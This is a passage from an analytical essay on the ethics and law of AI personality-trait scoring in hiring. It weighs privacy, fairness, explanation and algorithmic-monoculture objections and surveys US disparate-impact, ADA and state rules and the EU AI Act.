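Accuracy makes this objection stronger, since a wrong guess discloses nothing about her.

The worry long predates the software. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* (Wiggleton-Little and Callender, 2023) describes a US Senate subcommittee's investigation in 1964 and 1965 of personality tests for government employees. The subcommittee found true-or-false items about religious belief and sexual dreams. A bill to ban one of the tests from federal hiring had 35 sponsors in Congress but failed. Typical Big Five items, such as "is a reliable worker", are far less intrusive. A questionnaire also shows the applicant what the employer wants to know, and she can leave an item blank. She can't decline to answer in this way when software infers her traits without asking about them.

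The best reply is that human interviewers make such inferences all the time. An interviewer who notices an applicant's shaking hands and concludes that she is nervous hasn't violated her privacy. The second premise therefore proves little by itself, because everyone reveals things unintentionally when they meet people. Software differs mainly because it produces a lasting score that the company can copy and reuse, whereas an interviewer's impression fades.

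The third premise is too strong. People agree to reference checks because they want a job, and few would say this makes their consent worthless. The pressure to consent matters most when the employer has little need for the information. Privacy is therefore a strong objection to inferring a data-entry clerk's emotional stability from her voice, and a much weaker one to openly asking a future project manager how she organises her work.

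### Conduct and character

Many people feel that employers should judge applicants on what they have done or can do, not on what they are like. Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Personality Discrimination and the Wrongness of Hiring Based on Extraversion*, develop a version of this view:

1. It is wrong to hire on features that are irrelevant to the job.
2. It is wrong to hire on features that people can't control.
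3. In many jobs extraversion hardly affects performance, and people have little control over how extraverted they are.
4. Therefore it is wrong to hire on extraversion in those jobs.

They think the first two premises also explain why it is generally wrong to hire by race or sex. Because they treat control as a separate requirement, evidence that extraversion predicts performance would not refute the argument. They don't claim that the argument extends to conscientiousness, which may be more relevant to most jobs.

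The premise about control rules out too much, because an employer that ignored every unchosen advantage would have almost no basis for choosing between applicants. Cognitive ability is also hard to change, yet few people object to preferring quick learners for a job that involves a lot of learning. Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen support the premise with the finding that personality is 40 to 50% heritable, but heritability measures how far genes account for differences between people, not how far one person can change. The stability of people's rank on personality traits over the years is better evidence that control is limited.

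Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between achievements and potential is more persuasive. A professor's publications help predict her future work, but they are also things she has done. They argue that if extraverts do better work, the extraverts' records will show it, and the employer can hire on those records. This is a good argument when applicants are experienced, but it doesn't help with school leavers, who have no work record.

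Conduct and character are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Personality questionnaires mostly ask how people usually behave, so a conscientiousness score based on honest answers is a rough summary of past conduct. A forgetful person who meets every deadline with the help of lists and alarms can truthfully call herself reliable. Software that detected her forgetfulness from the way she talks would mark her down for a weakness she already manages.

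An employer that replaces trait scores with unstructured interviews will predict performance no better, and its interviewers will judge personality anyway. Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen cite interviews with recruitment consultants, who often understood a candidate's personality as sociability. One said that somebody who wanted to sit in the corner doing design calculations wouldn't fit in well. Without an extraversion score, interviewers could therefore make the same judgement without recording it. This argument is much weaker against structured interviews and work samples, which predict performance better.

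### Explanation and challenge

Kyle Behm applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket and learned from an insider that a personality test based on the Big Five had ruled him out. As Wiggleton-Little and Callender recount, he had noticed that some of its questions resembled those that clinicians had used to diagnose his bipolar disorder. Most applicants never find out why a company rejected them. The objection is:

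1. Someone who loses an important opportunity should be able to learn why and to challenge the decision.
2. A score that adds up hundreds of features of voice and wording gives her no claim about herself that she could dispute.
3. Therefore an employer should not reject her because of such a score.

Behm could at least see the questions, but an applicant scored on her pitch and choice of words has nothing comparable to cite.

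Human recruiters rarely explain themselves either, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their score for the first answer influenced their scores for the rest, which a rejection letter would not mention. The software's scores stayed stable through the day and depended less on the first answer. They were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later, although those outcomes partly reflect what other employers like. The tool was not a test of the Big Five, but if employers stop using software, recruiters with these biases may replace it.

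Unlike a recruiter, software can also be tested by changing one answer and running it again to see whether the score changes. But this may show what caused a rejection without justifying it. Telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had spoken faster doesn't explain why fast speakers should get the job. To challenge the decision properly, she needs to know which trait counted against her and why it matters for the work. She also needs to be able to offer other evidence, such as a reference or a trial shift, to someone who can reverse the decision. Employers can arrange this even if the law doesn't require it.

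### Rejection by every employer

Behm also applied to six other companies that used the same test, and none of them interviewed him. When many employers rely on the same or similar software, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) uses the term "outcome homogenisation" for the feared result. In the most extreme case, each applicant gets interviews everywhere or nowhere.

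Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, summarise an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel:

1. Shared software denies the same people human consideration at every employer.
2. There is a cheap, feasible way to reduce this, such as adding some randomness to each employer's screening.
3. People can reasonably reject a system that shuts them out when such an alternative exists.
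4. Therefore the shared system is unjust to them.

According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Deborah Hellman have also argued that exclusion on this scale is unfair even if the software is accurate overall.

The best data come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. The scores are not Big Five scores. They come from online games designed to measure characteristics such as risk-taking, trust and planning. If an applicant applies within 330 days for another job that pymetrics screens, the company reuses their results.

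On average, the software did not recommend about 42% of applications. If each position had rejected that share independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendation, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This comparison is rough because some positions reject far more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found more people rejected by every position they applied to than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

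Pymetrics then scored 939 of the applicants with 495 of its models for the study. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people who applied to a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The records contain no separate measure of ability, so some of the people who received no recommendations for the jobs they applied to may have been poor candidates for all of them.

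Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whether or not the employers use the same ranking. With a shared ranking, the runner-up at the first company becomes the top candidate at the second. Bias should also be easier to find in one algorithm than in 90. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a model in which a shared algorithm can leave employers worse off but applicants better off on average, presumably because those who pass can choose among more offers.

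Hedden and Raghavan's point about the number of jobs is sound, but another part of their reply fits personality badly. They answer the worry that the same people will be jobless year after year by saying that any decent algorithm will respond to things that change, such as recent performance and new qualifications. But an accurate trait score changes slowly because the trait does. Using several suppliers wouldn't help much either, since accurate measures of conscientiousness would agree with one another. If every employer rejected the bottom fifth on conscientiousness, about 38% of those rejected would have been in the top half for performance. To give those people a chance, employers would have to look at different kinds of evidence.

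### How applicants react

Applicants' reactions show whether the objections reflect what applicants care about, though they can't settle whether a practice is wrong. For *Applicant reactions to algorithm- versus recruiter-based evaluations of an asynchronous video interview* (2024), Oostrom, Holtrop and colleagues had people apply online for a fictional management traineeship. A Dutch research note on the project, *Hoe ervaren sollicitanten de inzet van AI in het selectieproces?*, describes the first study. Participants recorded answers to eight questions about extraversion and conscientiousness and filled in a personality questionnaire. A week later, each received a letter inviting them to the next round or rejecting them. Some letters said that a recruiter had personally evaluated the applicant, and others that an algorithm had and no human had looked at the profile. In fact, the questionnaire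 scores decided the outcome in both cases.

The 172 participants in the analysis rated the algorithm's procedure as less fair by about 0.6 standard deviations. They were also less willing to accept its decision (by about 0.4) and found it creepier (by about 0.35). Whether the letter contained good or bad news made little difference. A second study of 276 people again found lower ratings for fairness and for how well the procedure seemed to predict performance. It also found tentative evidence that people object no more to an analysis of their non-verbal behaviour than to an analysis of their words.

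These participants had no real job at stake, and the first study dropped 125 of the 297 people who finished it because they hadn't paid enough attention. Real applicants might overlook a line about an algorithm too. Still, other studies have often found the same general result. Moritz and Pomrehn's *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* combined 53 studies of 24,578 people and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of fairness, trust and the employer's attractiveness.

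Applicants seem much less troubled when software asks the questions and a person decides. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), adds that 18% more of them started work, 17% more were still there after 30 days, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly. This is some evidence that better information can help workers as well as employers. In another group, who could choose their interviewer, nearly four in five picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, though convenience may explain much of that.

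Applicants can act differently from how they answer surveys. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs to different interview formats. About 85% continued when there was no interview, about 68% when it was live and online, and about 40% when they had to record their answers alone. Even well-qualified people dropped out, and a separate experiment suggested that they saw the recorded format as less fair and expected more competition. Because people were to evaluate some of the recordings and software the others, the drop doesn't measure hostility to AI scoring. It shows that many applicants will refuse an assessment when they can, though those who need the job most may be the least able to refuse.

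### A dangerous job

The objections are weakest when a trait predicts whether someone will get other people killed. Suppose that at a company that repairs high-voltage power lines, 3% of technicians in the lowest tenth on conscientiousness cause a serious accident each year, compared with 1% of the rest. If the company ignores the trait, 1,000 technicians will cause about 12 accidents a year. If it replaces the lowest tenth with higher-scoring applicants, they will cause about 10. It will have turned away 100 people, 97 of whom would not have caused a serious accident that year. Over a 20-year career, however, about 46% of the low scorers would cause at least one, compared with 18% of the others.

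Räsänen and Lippert-Rasmussen discuss a similar case, an airline that rejects pilots who are too short to reach the controls. They think this is unfair to short people but that safety outweighs the unfairness, unless the airline can get a cockpit that shorter pilots can use. By the same reasoning, the power company could use conscientiousness, since the technicians' colleagues share the risk. But just as the airline should look for a different cockpit, the company should first try measures such as checklists or a device that cuts the power automatically. If the device reduced the accident rates to 0.03% and 0.01%, rejecting the lowest tenth would prevent only one accident every 50 years.

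The danger also gives the company a good reason to want information that would otherwise be private, but no reason to be secretive. The company could tell applicants that it is assessing carefulness and why. A careless applicant may lie on a questionnaire, which is a good reason to observe behaviour instead, but a simulated repair would do this more directly than a voice analysis. The assessor could see whether the applicant checks that the line is dead before touching it, and the applicant could dispute the assessor's account or ask to repeat the test. If the simulation predicts accidents as well as the trait score does, the company doesn't need the score.

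Other power companies would probably reject the same applicant, and here that seems justified. The danger is the same at each company, and adding randomness to the decisions would only give some crews a more dangerous colleague. But this argument applies to only one occupation, and it doesn't justify rejecting her for a job in the company's billing office.

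## What does the law in the United States require?

No general federal law requires a hiring test to be accurate. A company can legally reject applicants on a conscientiousness score that measures nothing, as long as the score doesn't unlawfully disadvantage a protected group and the company follows other rules, such as those on medical examinations and background reports. Legal challenges to trait scores therefore depend on whom the scores exclude, what they reveal and how the employer got them, and evidence that the test is valid matters mainly as a defence.

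### Disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that this covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group. Duke Power had required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black people than White people, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The company lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

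Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
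3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a call centre uses an interview model with the gender gap described earlier, so that 20% of women but 10% of men pass on extraversion. A rejected man could probably prove the first step, since Title VII protects men as well as women. The employer would then have to show that the score is related to call-centre work. If the employer succeeded, the man could point to an ordinary questionnaire, which is cheaper and showed a much smaller gap. He would have to prove that the questionnaire works equally well, which may not be hard because there is so little evidence that video scores predict job performance.

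A race claim against a conscientiousness questionnaire would often fail at the first step, because Black and White applicants get nearly the same average scores. The employer would then not have to defend the test, even if it was a poor one. An employer that finds a gap can't remove it by adjusting scores or setting different cut-offs for each group, because the 1991 amendments forbid both.

### What the Uniform Guidelines ask for

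The statute doesn't define "job related". In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) to fill the gap. Under the Guidelines, using a test with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, and they accept three kinds of evidence:

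- Criterion-related validity means data showing that scores predict important parts of the work or correlate with them.
- Content validity means that the test reproduces important parts of the job, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the test measures a characteristic and that the characteristic is important for success in the job.

An employer can't defend a personality score mainly by content validity, because the Guidelines rule out that approach for tests that claim to measure traits. The employer needs a criterion-related study or evidence of construct validity. To establish construct validity, it has to show both that the score reflects the trait and that the trait matters for the job, with support from at least one criterion-related study. Under the Guidelines, a test's reputation, its publisher's promotional material and customers' testimonials can't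 substitute for evidence of validity.

A correlation generally has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.21, typical for a conscientiousness questionnaire, is significant with about 90 employees. A correlation of 0.08, the rough estimate for software that measures the trait only indirectly, needs about 600. Small employers can rely on someone else's study if it covered very similar jobs, but a supplier must first have run such a study.

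The documentation requirements are extensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. They include a full description of how the employer measured performance and any statistical corrections it made for unreliable measures or range restriction.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, on 30 September 2025 the EEOC stopped investigating cases based only on disparate impact. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal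 Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, gave up such cases in August 2026.

The most detailed attack came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution forbids the government to make employers discriminate by race, or to push them towards it.
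2. Nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group.
3. If employers must prove every such practice valid to a demanding standard, many will adjust their decisions by race to avoid being sued.
4. Disparate impact is therefore lawful only as a way of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination.

New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII by doing so.

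On the office's reading, an employer has to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Requirements such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation would count as job-related unless the applicant showed otherwise. Applicants would also have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that their alternative was no worse on cost or effectiveness, and they would lose if that was reasonably debatable.

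This would make trait scores very easy to defend. Conscientious people plausibly do better work, so an employer might never have to show that its software actually measures conscientiousness. The call-centre product described at the beginning, whose scores barely predict performance, could pass just because of the trait it claims to measure.

The second premise has some merit, and a small company can hardly be expected to produce 34 items of documentation. But the office's standard seems too low for the words of the statute. "Necessity" ordinarily means more than convenience, and in 1991 Congress returned the burden of proof to employers after the Supreme Court had placed it on workers. The third premise also treats changing a test as the usual route to racial preferences. But an employer that drops an invalid score for everyone has given no applicant a preference. Burrows (2026), a former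 chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the legal question for any screening device, including software, is whether it measures what the job requires.

### Where the Guidelines stand

On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). But federal agencies have started to drop the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed them from the rules for the government's own hiring but kept the requirement that tests be job-related and rest on a sound job analysis. That change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and changes little for private employers.

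The EEOC and the Justice Department each sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines on 16 October. The *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), the government's list of rules under review, still listed both as pending in late October. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the most detailed federal account of what counts as proof but leave Title VII unchanged, including the employer's duty to show that a test is job-related.

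It could also make the first step harder to prove. Applicants need to know how many people in each group applied and how many passed, and many employers keep those figures because of the Guidelines. The EEOC is also trying to end the yearly reports in which large employers give the race and sex of their staff, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Losing those reports would matter less because they cover employees, not applicants.

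### Who can still bring a claim

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a statute. Applicants can still sue under Title VII. They must first file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court after the agency closes it. They lose the help of an investigator who can demand an employer's records at public expense. Without that help, a rejected applicant may struggle to learn that a trait score was involved, let alone how other applicants did. Employers will also use the office's arguments in court, and some judges may accept them.

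Several states are moving in the opposite direction. DCI Consulting reports that some have written disparate impact into state law and some have formally adopted the Uniform Guidelines. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 stating that disparate-impact claims are valid under state and federal law. A national employer that stops validating its tests because of the federal opinion would therefore take a considerable risk.

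### When a personality test becomes a medical examination

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids employers to ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a conditional job offer, though they may ask whether an applicant can do the job. A psychological test can count as a medical examination. If it does, an employer who gives it before a conditional offer breaks the law, even if the test predicts performance well and nobody fails it.

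The leading case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, required employees who wanted promotion to take a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders. Steven Karraker and two of his brothers sued. The company replied that it scored the answers only for personality traits relevant to work and had no psychologist interpret them.

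The federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin nevertheless ruled that the test was a medical examination, because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and using it harmed the prospects of people with mental illnesses. Someone with a paranoid disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and so could lose the promotion, whatever the company meant to measure.

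A Big Five questionnaire, by contrast, is designed to describe ordinary differences between people. The EEOC drew a similar distinction in its 1995 guidance. A test that measures only things like honesty, tastes and habits is not medical, but one that provides evidence of a mental disorder is. One of the EEOC's examples of a medical test is a hypothetical one that shows whether applicants have excessive anxiety, depression or certain compulsive disorders.

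Questions about meeting deadlines are very different from that example. Questions about neuroticism are much more similar to it, since the BFI-2 has facets called anxiety and depression. The employer could argue that these measure everyday worry and sadness, and that no score on them is a diagnosis. This is a reasonable defence of a single emotional stability score. The argument is weaker if the employer receives a separate depression score and rejects people for it, or if the items closely resemble a clinic's screening questions, as Kyle Behm thought they did in the Kroger test. Inferring the trait from an applicant's voice could also count as a medical examination if the supplier built or advertised the software to detect depression. *Karraker* supports looking at a test's design and effects as well as the employer's stated purpose, but it doesn't settle any of these cases.

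Under the ADA, an employer may not use even a non-medical test that screens out a person with a disability, or tends to screen out disabled people as a group, unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An autistic applicant rejected for low extraversion could challenge her own rejection without showing that the test fails the four-fifths rule. If the job were data entry, the employer would have difficulty showing that extraversion is necessary. The employer must also provide reasonable accommodation, for example by letting someone who stutters answer in writing.

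### The complaints about Aon and Criteria

In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, asked the FTC to investigate Aon, a large insurance broker and consultancy that also sells hiring tests. The complaint covered a cognitive test in the form of a game, a tool that scores video interviews, and a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15. The ACLU alleged that Aon deceived employers by marketing the products as free of bias. It argued that ADEPT-15 scores traits, such as liveliness and positivity, that overlap with characteristics of autism and of conditions such as depression. The ACLU also filed discrimination charges with the EEOC on behalf of an autistic applicant. Aon said that its assessments follow legal and professional guidelines.

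The FTC's retreat from disparate impact doesn't resolve the main charge against Aon, because telling customers that a test is free of bias can be deceptive whether or not the FTC pursues the discrimination itself. But the complaint is about Aon's claims, so even if it succeeded, it would not establish that the law bars employers from using the questionnaire.

The ACLU (2026) filed the second complaint, about Criteria Corporation, with California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October. It focuses on Emotify, a test of emotional intelligence in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU says that Emotify closely resembles tests that clinicians use to diagnose autism, and argues that it is therefore probably a medical or psychological examination, which both the ADA and California law forbid before a conditional offer. The ACLU also raises concerns about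 Criteria's personality tests and its AI tools for interviewing applicants and monitoring them during tests.

If the department agrees about Emotify, its decision would not automatically apply to the Big Five. Clinicians directly test the ability to recognise emotions in faces, whereas a statement such as "I keep things tidy" is not part of any diagnostic procedure. However, a ruling that resemblance to a clinical test is enough would strengthen the case against questionnaires with items about low mood and panic. Both complaints request an investigation and contain only allegations.

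### Suing the supplier

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, but it is unclear when a software company counts as one of these. A court is considering the question in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that companies using its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. He also alleges that some applications included a Workday-branded assessment or personality test that was likely to reveal mental health conditions.

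In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally let it proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that her ruling of 22 June 2026 let most of the remaining claims proceed. She held that California law can apply to Workday's screening for jobs in other states, because the company allegedly directed the screening from California. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

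These rulings address whether the law would give Mobley a case if his allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did and says its technology assesses only qualifications. The federal retreat is also less likely to affect the age claims, because age discrimination falls under a separate statute that the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address.

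*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court in January 2026, doesn't depend on discrimination. Mills reports that the applicants accuse Eightfold of gathering data from sources such as social media profiles and scoring how likely people are to succeed, without telling them. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that governs credit and background checks. Eightfold has said it doesn't scrape social media.

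Personality scores fit the Fair Credit Reporting Act's definition of a consumer report well, because it includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics that an employer uses in hiring. If a trait score is a consumer report, the employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain it and must give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. She can also dispute errors. These rights would give applicants much of the explanation and opportunity to challenge scores that they now lack.

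But the supplier has to be a consumer reporting agency, meaning a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to provide reports to others. A company that infers personality from LinkedIn pages and sells the profiles seems to fit this definition better than a company whose software only adds up answers that applicants gave to the employer. The court has not decided whether the law covers Eightfold's scores, and the applicants' description of how the product works is still an allegation.

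### State and city rules

Rules on automated employment decisions from California's Civil Rights Council took effect on 1 October 2025. They expressly cover tests that assess personality and software that analyses facial expressions, word choice or voice in online interviews. The rules confirm that the state's ban on discrimination applies to these tools and that an assessment likely to reveal a disability may be an unlawful medical or psychological inquiry. They also define companies that screen applicants on an employer's behalf as its agents. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer did any and what it did about the results.

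Separate California privacy rules take effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring will have to tell applicants beforehand and, if asked, explain how the software works. Applicants will be able to opt out unless the software only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A company relying on this exception will need some evidence that its scores work, so validity may become a condition of using the software as well as a defence.

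Illinois has three laws that matter for trait scoring:

| Law | In force since | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric Information Privacy Act | 2008 | Written notice and consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry |
| Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | 2020 | Notice, consent and an explanation of how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates |
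| Amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act | 1 January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI in hiring, and no use that has the effect of discriminating |

The biometric law creates the most risk for suppliers because individuals can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, though since 2024 repeated scans of the same person count only once. A supplier that maps the faces of 10,000 applicants without proper consent could owe $10 million to $50 million. Software that scores only the transcript avoids most of this risk unless it also collects a voiceprint.

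The video interview law also lets an applicant have her recording deleted within 30 days of asking. But the explanation she receives can be very general. An employer could tell her that the software evaluates speech and word choice without saying that it marks people down for short answers.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year, publish the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. According to Mills, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first real fines. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

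The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't cover disability or age, and it doesn't test whether the scores measure a trait or predict performance. For tools that give a score, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median, which can hide larger gaps among the highest scorers. For example, given the average difference in extraversion between White and Black test takers, the audit would report a ratio of about 0.88 between the Black and White shares. If an employer set a cutoff that only the top fifth of White applicants passed, the ratio of pass rates would be 0.79. The city doesn't forbid tools with a poor ratio. The employer only has to publish the ratio, though an applicant could then use it as evidence in a discrimination case.

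Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in hiring and other important decisions. Employers also had to assess the systems' effects, explain rejections, and let people correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where possible. The legislature postponed the law from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it. Many published summaries describe the 2024 version, so employers recruiting there should check the current statute.

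## What does the law in the European Union and the United Kingdom require?

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every European Union member state, will require companies that sell trait-scoring software to test and document it whether or not any applicant complains. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits how employers use applicants' data and how far they can leave decisions to software. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on its own version of the GDPR and on equality law.

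### Why trait scoring is high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it calls high-risk, and Annex III lists recruitment, including the evaluation of candidates, among the purposes that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to trait scoring, in which software scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them to decide who gets an interview.

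A hiring assessment is still high-risk under the EU AI Act if a recruiter reviews every score, because the classification depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but never systems that profile people. Scoring a candidate's conscientiousness is profiling, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or behaviour.

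The draft guidelines date from 19 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and consultation closed on 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The final guidelines could differ, but Annex III itself mentions evaluating candidates.

### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many published summaries still give the earlier date. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one, on quality management.

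The rules will cover a system on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same system for years without meeting the new requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030.

It is unclear how this applies to a product built on a language model that the supplier replaces every few months. Replacing the model should probably count as a significant change, since two versions from the same family can rank the same answers very differently. But a supplier could argue that the design is the same and only a component is new.

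### What suppliers and employers will have to do

From December 2027, the supplier of a new trait-scoring system must:

- identify risks to applicants' rights, reduce them, and keep monitoring the system after selling it
- use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing, and check the data for bias
- state the system's accuracy in the instructions and design it so that people can oversee it
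- keep technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping and register the system in an EU database

The supplier normally checks its own compliance. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require assessment by an outside body, so a company that scores transcripts can declare its product compliant without outside assessment.

Employers must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to overrule a score, and tell applicants that the system is in use. Most private employers don't have to carry out the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the Act requires of public bodies. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

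Under the EU's AI Act, a rejected applicant will be able to ask the employer to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The provision granting this right has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't use the right yet.

The 2026 amendment also lets employers as well as suppliers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias if other data isn't enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. An employer could therefore ask volunteers about autism or a stutter to test whether its software gives them lower scores, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

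### Three systems and the ban on inferring emotions

The Act's outright bans already apply. Since 2 February 2025, one of them has prohibited employers from using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking a ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the emotion ban.

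The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines apply the ban to recruitment and probation, and to emotions inferred from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice patterns. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A measurement of facial movement can qualify even if nobody uses it to identify the person.

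The boundary looks different for each of three systems:

| System | High-risk under Annex III? | Covered by the emotion ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed questionnaire, scored by a fixed key | Probably not | No |
| Model that scores a transcript for extraversion | Yes | Probably not |
| Video model that scores emotional stability from facial tension | Yes, if it is legal at all | Probably |

The questionnaire probably falls outside the Act because it isn't an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The questionnaire is scored by such a rule, which reverses six answers and averages twelve. A forced-choice test is harder to classify, because the weight of each statement comes from a statistical model fitted to thousands of people's answers.

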